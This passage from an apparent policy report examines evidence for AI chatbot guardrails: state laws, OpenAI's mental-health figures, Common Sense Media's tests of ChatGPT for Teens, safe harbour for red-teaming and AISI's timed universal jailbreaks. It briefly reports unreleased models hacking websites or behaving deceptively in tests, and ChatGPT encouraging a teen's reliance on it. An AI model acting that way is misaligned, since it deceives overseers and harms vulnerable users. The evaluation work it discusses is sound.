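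Lock-in is already visible in New York. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported the state's second law in October, eight months after the opinion paper came out. The bill's text expressly leaves the earlier law, including its three-hour reminder, unchanged. Five weeks after the paper appeared, Washington's governor signed the version with hourly reminders for minors. Other legislatures may copy the rule, since state lawmakers introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

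California is a partial counterexample, because it repealed its three-hour rule less than a year after it took effect. But lawmakers replaced it with another untested schedule, and the new law doesn't require anyone to test whether periodic notices help.

### When a measure is cheap and obviously sensible

A legislator could fairly object that nobody runs a trial before installing a handrail, and that requiring a study of every small precaution would delay many useful ones. Adding a line of text to a screen costs almost nothing, and the people it might protect include children.

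The objection holds when the measure achieves its purpose fairly directly, with little that can go wrong in between. The worst plausible side effect must also be small, even for the most vulnerable users, and whoever imposed the measure must be able to withdraw it quickly.

A notice at the start of a first conversation with a chatbot comes close to meeting all three. It is meant to stop people from mistaking the chatbot for a person, and it does so once they read and understand it. People also have a claim to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing improves their health. A clear label on a deepfake of a politician has a similar justification, as long as nobody relies on it to cancel the deepfake's effect on voters.

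The repeated reminder doesn't meet them. It is meant to reduce emotional dependence, which requires changing how people feel and behave over weeks. The feared side effect is serious and would affect lonely people. New York would also have to pass another law to remove the reminder. The company can display it cheaply, but isn't the one harmed if a user takes it badly.

Common sense is not a reliable guide either. Requiring students to read before they could use an AI tutor also seemed sensible, but it lowered their scores. It is harder to say how long to wait for proof when the danger may be urgent, but there is less need to wait with a measure this cheap. If the law allows, an app can randomly vary the wording and timing of a message from the day it launches, at almost no extra cost.

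## Evidence from AI companies

Only the company that runs an app can randomly vary what all its users see. Outsiders have to recruit volunteers, and usually can't recruit enough to study a rare harm. Companies also hold the conversation logs, which record how often a danger comes up and how the product responded. xAI is therefore better placed than any outside group to find out whether its January limits on Grok worked.

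Companies can also test a model before anyone else has access to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

Companies also know which guardrails they tried and dropped, and outsiders seldom do. Suppose companies test 40 guardrails, of which 10 work. If the tests detect 80% of the working ones and wrongly pass 5% of the others, 8 guardrails that work will pass, along with 1 or 2 that don't. If the companies publish only the successes, outsiders can't tell which of the 9 or 10 published guardrails don't work. A rival may also waste months on one of the 30 or so that failed.

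### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) combines clinicians' ratings with estimates from real conversations. The company first estimated how common three kinds of trouble are.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
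| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

About 1,500 of every million weekly users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To predict what share of its alerts would be correct, the company behind the parental alert would need a similar figure for teenagers.

OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, since small differences in method can greatly affect measurements of such a rare problem. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide, and a classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 800 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the company would report 0.18% when the true figure is 0.10%. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false positives but doesn't publish the error rates readers would need to correct for them. In WildChat, an outside dataset that provides a rough check,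 self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries, the same share that OpenAI reports for messages, although the two counts define the category differently.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. It estimates that undesired responses fell by 65% to 80%, where "undesired" means not fully in line with the company's own guidelines. The table shows the fall on each of its three measures.

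| How OpenAI measured the fall | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from real conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings on hard cases | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated grading on hard cases | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 89% | 61% | 94% |

The bottom row is calculated from pass rates. For suicide and self-harm, the pass rate rose from 77% to 91%, so the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. All nine figures show improvement, so the model probably did get better by the company's own standard, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

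Testing on hard cases tends to exaggerate improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 10% of cases, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the cases the old model failed, the old model fails all of them and the new one about 10%. Failures appear to fall by 90%, although neither model is better. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August model passed 27% of the mental health cases, but the same effect could explain part of the 89% drop in failures. On two older sets of self-harm tests, failures fell by only 47% and 44%.

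The estimates from real conversations avoid this problem, but OpenAI doesn't publish the failure rates behind them. If 0.05% of a billion messages (500,000) show signs of suicidal thinking, a 65% fall could mean 17,500 bad replies instead of 50,000, or 1,750 instead of 5,000. The company had made other changes, such as expanding access to crisis hotlines and sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. It could have isolated the update's effect by giving it to a random half of users for two weeks.

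The clinicians' ratings depend least on OpenAI's software, but the raters belonged to a network that OpenAI set up, and some members of that network also wrote ideal replies for the company. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone did both jobs, or whether raters knew which model had written a reply. The raters agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If they called half of the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.4 to 0.5. If they called only a fifth undesirable, kappa would be about 0.1 to 0.3, roughly as poor as the agreement among the three psychiatrists who rated replies in the study by Jafari and colleagues.

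These figures provide evidence up to the second of the four links, which is what the model does. The estimates from real conversations show how the model behaves in ordinary use, which benchmarks can't do. The figures don't cover what users did next, such as calling a helpline or opening another chatbot.

To check the claim, an outsider would need the full guidelines, the number of conversations and failures before and after the update, and the classifier's error rates. Clinicians whom the company didn't choose would also have to grade a random sample of conversations, with identifying details removed. Testing the third link would require a comparison group and a record of how users fared, such as a follow-up survey.

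OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports later results, again without user outcomes. The company had added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can use in later conversations. In tests that simulated high-risk situations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a 50% improvement means, for example, a rise from 60% to 90% or from 40% to 90%. It also checked whether the notes made ordinary replies worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

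New York's second chatbot law limits what a chatbot can use from earlier sessions. If the 39% gain carries over to real teenagers, there is more reason to worry that this limit could make some replies to suicidal minors less safe.

### How companies define sufficient evidence

OpenAI's figures don't establish how low a failure rate has to be. For catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, companies could specify this in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for keeping such risks acceptable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard.

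Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better using practices that already exist.

The criteria closest to the evidence for a guardrail show a sharp drop from description to proof.

| What the framework should contain | Best score | What the companies offer |
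|---|---|---|
| A description of what misuse safeguards must achieve | 75% | OpenAI names resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring of use and restricted access |
| A number that the safeguards must reach | 10% | No company sets one, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% |
| Proof that the safeguards are good enough | 25% | Some commit to tests, but none provides proof |
| Outside verification of that proof | 25% | OpenAI and G42 describe it but don't make it mandatory |
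| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | No company makes one |

Without a number, a company can decide after seeing the results that they are good enough. Meta's framework, for example, refers to reducing risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little risk. This is a valid use of marginal risk for a single decision, but if every company reasons this way, standards can fall across the industry.

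The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the report of test results that it had promised in its framework. A company could also score well with a precise threshold that is far too lax. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. Meta scored 21% here but 5% in AI Lab Watch's assessment, which covers more than frameworks. Anthropic published a new version of its framework in February 2026, so its score of 34% applies to an older version.

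### Sources of bias

A company can mislead with accurate numbers by choosing which ones to emphasise. OpenAI put its 65% to 80% figure at the top of its announcement and the clinicians' 39% to 52% figure further down. But it did publish the lower figure, and the addendum also lists a small rise, from 49% to 52%, in the rate of false answers on a test of short factual questions.

The company also decides what counts as success. OpenAI uses the same guidelines to train the model and to grade it, so a model that has learned them will score well whether or not they help anyone. This matters more because clinicians often disagree about the right reply.

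Researchers with ties to a company may also unintentionally favour its product. Employees of the makers worked on the studies of Woebot, Verily's crisis filter and the chatbot Ash, and all three studies reported good safety results. They also included details that let outsiders see the limits of those results, such as the Verily filter's much higher false-alarm rate on NVIDIA's messages. Three studies are too few to show how much such ties affect results, but they suggest that readers should look for unflattering details before deciding how far to trust a company's study.

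Release deadlines can lead companies to launch a model before the tests for it are ready. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better tests for emotional distress. By the time it ran the finished tests on the August model, people had been using that model for weeks. The model passed 27% of the hard mental health cases and 51% of those on emotional reliance. These scores are low partly because of how the cases were chosen, but OpenAI had no such scores when it decided to launch.

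David Robinson, a former senior employee at OpenAI, has since criticised this approach in public. He led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*, where he praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as Constantin reports. He also argued that finding problems and then improving guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. He wants AI companies to plan as slowly and carefully as operators of nuclear power plants do.

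OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. It also said it is making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. The decision to shelve Astra that same week supports the company's reply, because it shows that a failed test can stop a launch. Robinson's account is one person's judgement, but he was well placed to see how much time the safety reports got. A rushed report can be accurate and still leave out slow work, such as following users for several months.

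Legal exposure can discourage a company from looking for harm. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks adequately, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a company studies whether its chatbot makes suicidal users worse and finds that it does, the study becomes evidence against the company, while a company that never looks can say that it didn't know. But hiding a bad result is riskier than publishing it, so the same laws may discourage companies from looking for harm and encourage them to publish what they do find. This argument rests on incentives, and the lawsuits don't show that OpenAI avoided any study.

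The same pressure discourages specific promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. Promising a jailbreak rate below 1% therefore exposes a developer to fines in a way that promising "moderate" risk does not.

OpenAI responded to the lawsuits by citing parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Citing these guardrails doesn't show that they reduced harm.

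### What a credible company report contains

Despite these biases, some questions are almost impossible to answer without companies. A trial that tested the alert by randomising only flagged teenagers would need about 10,600 of them. If teenagers showed signs of suicidal planning as often as ChatGPT users in general, about 7 million teenage weekly users would provide that many in a week.

Companies also work fast. OpenAI replaced the August model within seven weeks, whereas the laboratory trial of novices in biology took four people more than a year. OpenAI's engineers know exactly what changed between two versions of a model, and the company can consult a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Outsiders who ignored company evidence would know less about the dangers and the remedies.

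A credible report on a guardrail would contain:

- the main measure and the smallest effect worth having, in a plan that the company dated and published before it saw any results
- the number of cases and failures behind every percentage, with and without the guardrail
- the error rates of any classifier or automated grader, checked against a random sample that people reviewed
- who rated the results, who paid them and whether they knew which version they were rating
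- side effects, including over-refusal, and separate results for the users at greatest risk
- what happened to users afterwards, or a plain statement that nobody measured it
- related guardrails that the company tested and dropped, with the reasons

OpenAI's October 2025 publications provide some of what robust evidence requires. They name the versions compared, state how many replies clinicians rated and report that clinicians disagreed. They lack a plan published in advance, failure rates in real conversations and any account of what happened to users.

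### Compelled disclosure

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand records that companies would rather keep private. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October 2026. It asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

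The agency investigates practices that may be unfair or deceptive, so it is useful to request marketing and safeguard records together. Its staff can then compare what a company told the public with what its employees knew. In principle, they could check a claim of 65% fewer undesired responses against the counts it was based on.

The demands are less useful for finding out whether guardrails reduce harm. They followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so the replies may contain little about users in distress. The documents also go to investigators preparing for possible litigation, and researchers may never see them. The files can't include a comparison of users with and without a guardrail if the company never made one.

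Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands. Testimony could reveal guardrails that a company discussed and dropped without writing a report. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

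## Evidence from civil society groups

Civil society groups can't demand a company's records, but they can open accounts and use its product as customers. In October 2026 the American non-profit Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, published a test of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers, including a real parental alert. It reported that the alerts and several other protections did not work as parents would expect. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before its parental controls were fully active.

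### What these groups do

Much of civil society groups' work is product testing. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that its testers pose as teenagers ranging from curious to vulnerable. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, uses accounts registered to teenagers where possible. Its testers often repeat a prompt because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time.

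Testers who use the finished product can also find harms that nobody had thought to measure. When one tester played a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two replies the user preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. A benchmark that scores only a model's replies would miss both interruptions.

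Civil society groups also gather accounts from the people affected and turn their findings into proposals. Researchers at Data & Society, an American research organisation, have spent more than a year talking to chatbot users, therapists and developers. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) used tests of products such as Character.AI and Replika to recommend safety standards, and advised that nobody under 18 use such companions.

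### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model, for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. In its launch announcement, *ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI promised stronger default protections in areas such as self-harm and eating disorders. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, quoted in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), said OpenAI's publicity would lead parents to expect the chatbot to tell them if their child was in trouble, not to act like a friend, and to help with homework without simply doing it.

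The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two rounds of testing, from 13 July to 17 August and from 25 August to 28 September. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round. They used free and paid accounts with registered ages from 13 to 17, some linked to a parent's account, and a few accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts in both rounds and recorded what each reply offered.

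| Share of the 201 replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's main finding is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. The institute counted a reply as a miss if it urged the teenager to tell a parent but named no other resource. ChatGPT had missed 23% before the teen mode launched, so the mode did not create most of the problem. The three-point increase amounts to about six replies and could easily be due to chance.

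The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, especially for depression, where the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies gave some resource in each round, below the institute's 95% threshold. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although none of the 30 needed one.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds, and it generally withheld methods of self-harm. Clinical reviewers judged much of the advice in its later crisis replies sound.

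The institute found little change in how much ChatGPT behaved like a friend. It put 168 prompts to a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's account before and after the launch, and most of the replies were functionally identical. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to the chatbot too much, it answered in both rounds, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Under OpenAI's published rules, the model should avoid presenting itself as a teenager's friend. The institute supports its finding mainly with examples, so it is hard to judge how often the model broke the rules.

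The institute calls the launch a natural experiment, but there was no untreated group. The institute acknowledges that any change to the underlying model between July and September would look like an effect of the teen mode. Testers could have created a comparison group by sending the same 390 prompts from 19-year-olds' accounts in both rounds.

The institute did not calculate how closely its raters agreed. This matters little for deciding whether a reply names a hotline, but more for the experts' ratings of quality, because psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed poorly about such replies.

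### The dispute over parental alerts

The institute ran a separate test to find out what sets off an alert. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers, one who was suicidal, one who was cutting herself and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

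The main crisis tests ran for weeks on other accounts and produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those topics. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI said that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it needs this time to check that it is not connecting a teenager to the wrong adult.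 OpenAI says it has committed to alerting parents within an hour once the accounts are linked.

The institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that several accounts past the activation period had still produced no alerts.

OpenAI's explanation fits part of the pattern. The accounts that produced alerts were paid and had probably been linked for much longer than the new ones, which were free. The test therefore can't separate the effect of a sensitive history from the effects of linking time or account type. The institute's dates also cast some doubt on its inference. It dates the self-harm alert to 28 August, three days after the second round began, so unless testers had used that account earlier, it had days of history rather than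 weeks. OpenAI also didn't launch eating-disorder alerts until 10 September, so no earlier conversation about eating could have produced one.

The explanation doesn't excuse the alert, though, because a parent who had linked an account on a bad evening would have assumed that alerts were on. OpenAI updated its help pages only after the institute's tests, and its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now warns that alerts may take "up to a few hours" to start.

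The result is more damaging if more accounts were active. If the system sent an alert after half of such conversations, the chance of seeing no alerts would be one in eight with three active accounts and about one in a thousand with ten.

The Tech Times UK headline figure of two alerts across 450 prompts is not a detection rate. The psychiatrists judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but those 251 covered many conditions, and OpenAI promises alerts for only a few. Many prompts also came from the same conversations, and a parent doesn't need a new alert for every message.

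The two organisations already hold records that could settle most of this. For each conversation, the institute would need to publish the topic, the time it linked the accounts and the time of the first explicit message. OpenAI would need to publish when alerts became active on that account, whether its software flagged the conversation, when a reviewer saw it and what the reviewer decided. The reviewer's decision matters because OpenAI's staff check self-harm and eating-disorder cases before an alert goes out. No real teenager used these accounts, so publishing the records would not expose anyone's private conversations. The records would also show whether OpenAI needs a better detector, more reviewers or faster activation of alerts.

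OpenAI's objection about linking applies only to the alerts. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports its replies to three other findings.

| The institute's finding | OpenAI's reply | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT missed over a quarter of warranted crisis referrals | Its own data show more hotline resources displayed to under-18s | The share of crisis conversations that included a hotline, since the total can rise when more teenagers are in crisis |
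| Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen mode, even when testers said they were 13 | Age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks | A longer test, since the institute's lasted seven days |
| Teenagers can leave the study periods that parents set | This flexibility is deliberate | A decision about how much control parents should have |

### Funding and ratings

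Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates, ABC News reports. It also advised OpenAI on the design of ChatGPT's original parental controls, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*. The institute says it has full editorial independence. It showed OpenAI a draft to check for factual errors but gave the company no say over the findings. Teach Magazine describes a conflict-of-interest policy that keeps current employees and affiliates of funders off the institute's advisory board.

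The institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, so there is little sign that company funding softened its verdict. Funding could still influence which products it tests first, or how a funder's product compares with a rival's. Advocacy groups also have a reason to judge products too harshly, because alarming results attract attention and support for their campaigns. Publishing the size of each donation would help readers judge the risk of funder influence, and publishing the full test data would help them judge both risks.

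The counts deserve more weight than the rating. The institute bases the rating on the severity and likelihood of each documented harm, and rates a severe harm at least "High" even if it is unlikely. It states that its staff and advisers then apply their own judgement. They have no direct measure of likelihood, because scripted conversations can't show how often real teenagers come to harm.

The rating also comes with a recommendation to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. Keeping them off is an untested guardrail, and its effect would depend on what those teenagers turned to instead. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and rated using chatbots for this purpose "Unacceptable", so moving to a rival might not make teenagers any safer.

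### What a customer's test can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a guardrail can fail. It can also show that a company broke a promise, if the promise was precise. OpenAI warns on its help page that alerts may not identify every concern, so a single missed case doesn't break a promise. Its commitment to alert parents within an hour is more precise, but it applies only when OpenAI perceives a risk.

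ChatGPT missed referrals for 26% of the institute's prompts, but this figure does not measure how often it misses them in teenagers' conversations. The prompts included psychosis and mania, which may be much rarer in real use than low mood. The test also cannot show what happens after a missed referral, because nobody was in danger.

AI Forensics, the European non-profit that counted Grok's images, instead analysed images that Grok had posted publicly on X, mostly at real users' request. Its count therefore describes what Grok was producing there that week, which scripted requests could not have shown. But this method works only when the output is public. Teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT are private, so outsiders have to write their own prompts, and only OpenAI can estimate how often similar conversations occur.

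Scripted tests are better for studying rare situations, because a tester can pose as a suicidal 14-year-old as often as necessary and change one detail at a time.

### A stronger test of the alert

To test its theory about account history, the institute could open 40 accounts of the same type and link them all to parents' accounts for at least two weeks. During that time, a randomly chosen half would discuss only homework, and the other half would also discuss sensitive topics. Testers would then make the same explicit disclosure on every account and count the alerts that arrived within an hour and within a day. If 80% of the accounts with a sensitive history produced an alert and 20% of the others did, the sample-size formula for trials gives about seven accounts per group, so 20 per group would be ample.

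Another 20 accounts should send harmless messages that sound alarming, such as quotations from bleak songs. The institute reports that some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. This shows that faster alerts are possible, but they are of little use if most of them are wrong. Fake disclosures also take up time that reviewers could spend on real ones, which is a reason to keep the test small.

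The institute took a step towards preregistration in August. Before testing the new mode, it published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which set out the questions it wanted to answer. A full plan would also specify the number of accounts, the waiting time after linking and the result that would count as failure. Asking OpenAI at that stage to confirm the activation rules would have prevented much of the October dispute.

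In the wider test of crisis replies, two people should rate each reply without knowing which round it came from. The institute could then publish every prompt and reply with its date and account settings, and write new prompts for the next round.

### Data & Society's proposals for state laws

In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, which sets out Data & Society's recommendations to state lawmakers, Oduro (2026) argues that laws in California, New York and elsewhere rely too heavily on telling users that a chatbot isn't human. The people her colleagues spoke to already knew this and turned to chatbots because they were alone or ashamed to confide in anyone else.

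Oduro doesn't say how many people took part or how the researchers chose them. The participants' accounts agree with other studies of users attached to chatbots, and give good reason to doubt that confusion is the main problem. But they can't establish her broader claim that "most users" know what they are talking to, because people willing to discuss their chatbot use with researchers may be more aware of this than most.

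There is less evidence for the remedies. Oduro proposes banning designs that simulate human presence and requiring "downshifts", which make a conversation less intense after a certain time or when the user is in crisis. She cites no test of either. A downshift might help a user to stop, or it might feel like rejection to a lonely user, as seems to have happened when Replika's companions suddenly turned cold. Oduro does ask that downshifts for users in crisis be "clinically informed and tested", and this testing would produce useful evidence if a law also named the outcome to measure.

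She also wants chatbots to remind users regularly of their limitations and mental health risks, including during emotionally heavy exchanges. This is somewhat at odds with her criticism of existing notices. Her reminders would be more informative, but some would appear just when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear they could do the most harm.

Her proposals on reporting need less evidence, because they don't change what users experience. Companies would tell state officials how often their systems detect a crisis, how many cases the systems miss or wrongly flag, how long they take to hand a user over to human support, and when the companies change the model. Comparable figures for parental alerts would have settled much of what OpenAI and the institute argued about in October. A law would also need to require random reviews of unflagged conversations to make the count of missed cases meaningful.

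## Evidence from scholars, government institutes and auditors

OpenAI and the Youth AI Safety Institute could not settle their argument about parental alerts, partly because neither had published its records. A university team would have had no better access to OpenAI's records. A government institute might have obtained access by asking, and an auditor could have required it before accepting the work. But a company that grants access can usually also limit what the evaluator examines or publishes.

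### What scholars add

University researchers ran the trials that randomly assigned students to a guarded or an unguarded AI tutor. They are trained to look for a comparison group, and they lose little if a guardrail turns out to be useless. A company selling AI tutors would have had less reason to publish Bastani and colleagues' finding that an unguarded tutor harmed students.

Scholars also correct one another, and sometimes themselves. A legislator who relied on the first paper about Italy's ban on ChatGPT would have badly misjudged the harm it did, because a year later a larger study by the same two economists found no significant overall effect. Company announcements are rarely rechecked in this way, because only the company has the data.

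In peer review, other specialists read a paper before a journal publishes it. They can ask for missing checks, but they rarely see the raw records, so they can't vouch for them. Publication also doesn't mean that a paper's argument has been tested. The paper by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo on chatbot reminders appeared in a respected journal, but its claims still need to be tested in an experiment.

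### What holds scholars back

Academic work is slow compared with model updates. Bastani and colleagues waited about two years for a journal to publish their trial, while OpenAI updated its August 2025 model after seven weeks. By the time a study of how well a particular model handles suicidal messages is published, that model will often be unavailable.

Findings about people last longer than measurements of software. The next update may change a parental alert's detection rate, but it probably won't change how a parent reacts to a frightening message. Scholars therefore get more lasting value from studying what families do with an alert than from measuring its detection rate.

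They also lack conversation logs, so they rely on volunteers, invented prompts and collections such as WildChat.

Terms of service also expose testers to legal risk. They usually forbid users to get around a model's safeguards or generate harmful content, and a safety test often requires doing both. A company can close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. In the winter of 2023–24, the company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing how readily its image generator reproduced scenes from well-known films.

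In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and some 350 people signed an open letter asking companies to adopt them. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, a trusted body such as a university could vet researchers in advance, and anyone suspended by mistake could appeal.

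One objection to a safe harbour is that attackers would call themselves researchers. Making protection depend on conduct partly addresses this, because people would lose it if they used the results to hurt anyone or kept a dangerous flaw secret. Companies would still have to decide doubtful cases quickly, and they would sometimes be wrong.

Adoption has been partial. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter whose signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The chapter mainly covers large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, so it may not protect somebody who tests a parental alert. In the United States, the Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024 to exempt such research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly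 because the main obstacles seemed to be companies' terms of service and account bans.

A safe harbour also does not give researchers access to logs. A professor could pose as a suicidal 14-year-old to test whether an alert goes out, without losing the account, but would still not know how often real teenagers write such messages or what happens to them afterwards.

### What government institutes can see

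The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which wrote the five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards, has had access to models that the public can't use. Companies have given it some models before their release and some with their safeguards removed.

An unguarded copy is valuable because it shows how the model would respond without safeguards. Suppose a guarded model gives useful answers to 5 of 100 dangerous requests. A customer who sees only this version can't tell whether the safeguards stopped the other 95 answers or the model couldn't have given them anyway. If the unguarded version answers 60, the safeguards stopped 55. If it answers 8, they stopped only 3, and most of the apparent safety came from the model's inability to answer, which may not hold for the next version.

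AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the institute's experts took to break the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. They found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, in about 10 minutes for the earlier model. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

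The extra time is good evidence that safeguards can change what a system does. Researchers could also enter it directly into a misuse model such as Clymer and colleagues', which estimates risk from the time attackers lose. However, it doesn't show how many real attackers would give up after an hour, and two AI models are too few to establish a trend.

A public institute can also pay for research that companies have little reason to fund. Most of the researchers who ran the trial of a safety prompt for GPT-4o, for example, came from AISI.

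All this access depends on companies' goodwill. A company that expects a bad result can hand the model over late, leave out a version or attach conditions to publication. American testing has the same weakness. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). That is enough time to attack the safeguards, but not to repeat the eight-week laboratory trial of novices in biology or count injuries over six months. The order also directs agencies to develop benchmarks of cyber capabilities, which have little bearing on the risks to teenagers in distress.

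Government evaluators don't depend on company fees, but politicians can put pressure on them. The American testing centre, CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. A government may want a model cleared because it favours the industry, or condemned because it is in a dispute with the developer. Informal reporting makes such influence hard to trace. It would be easier to detect if the centre had to publish its findings by a fixed date and mark where it had removed material for security reasons.

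### What an audit involves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". By this definition, Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT was not an audit, because its testers saw only what a customer sees.

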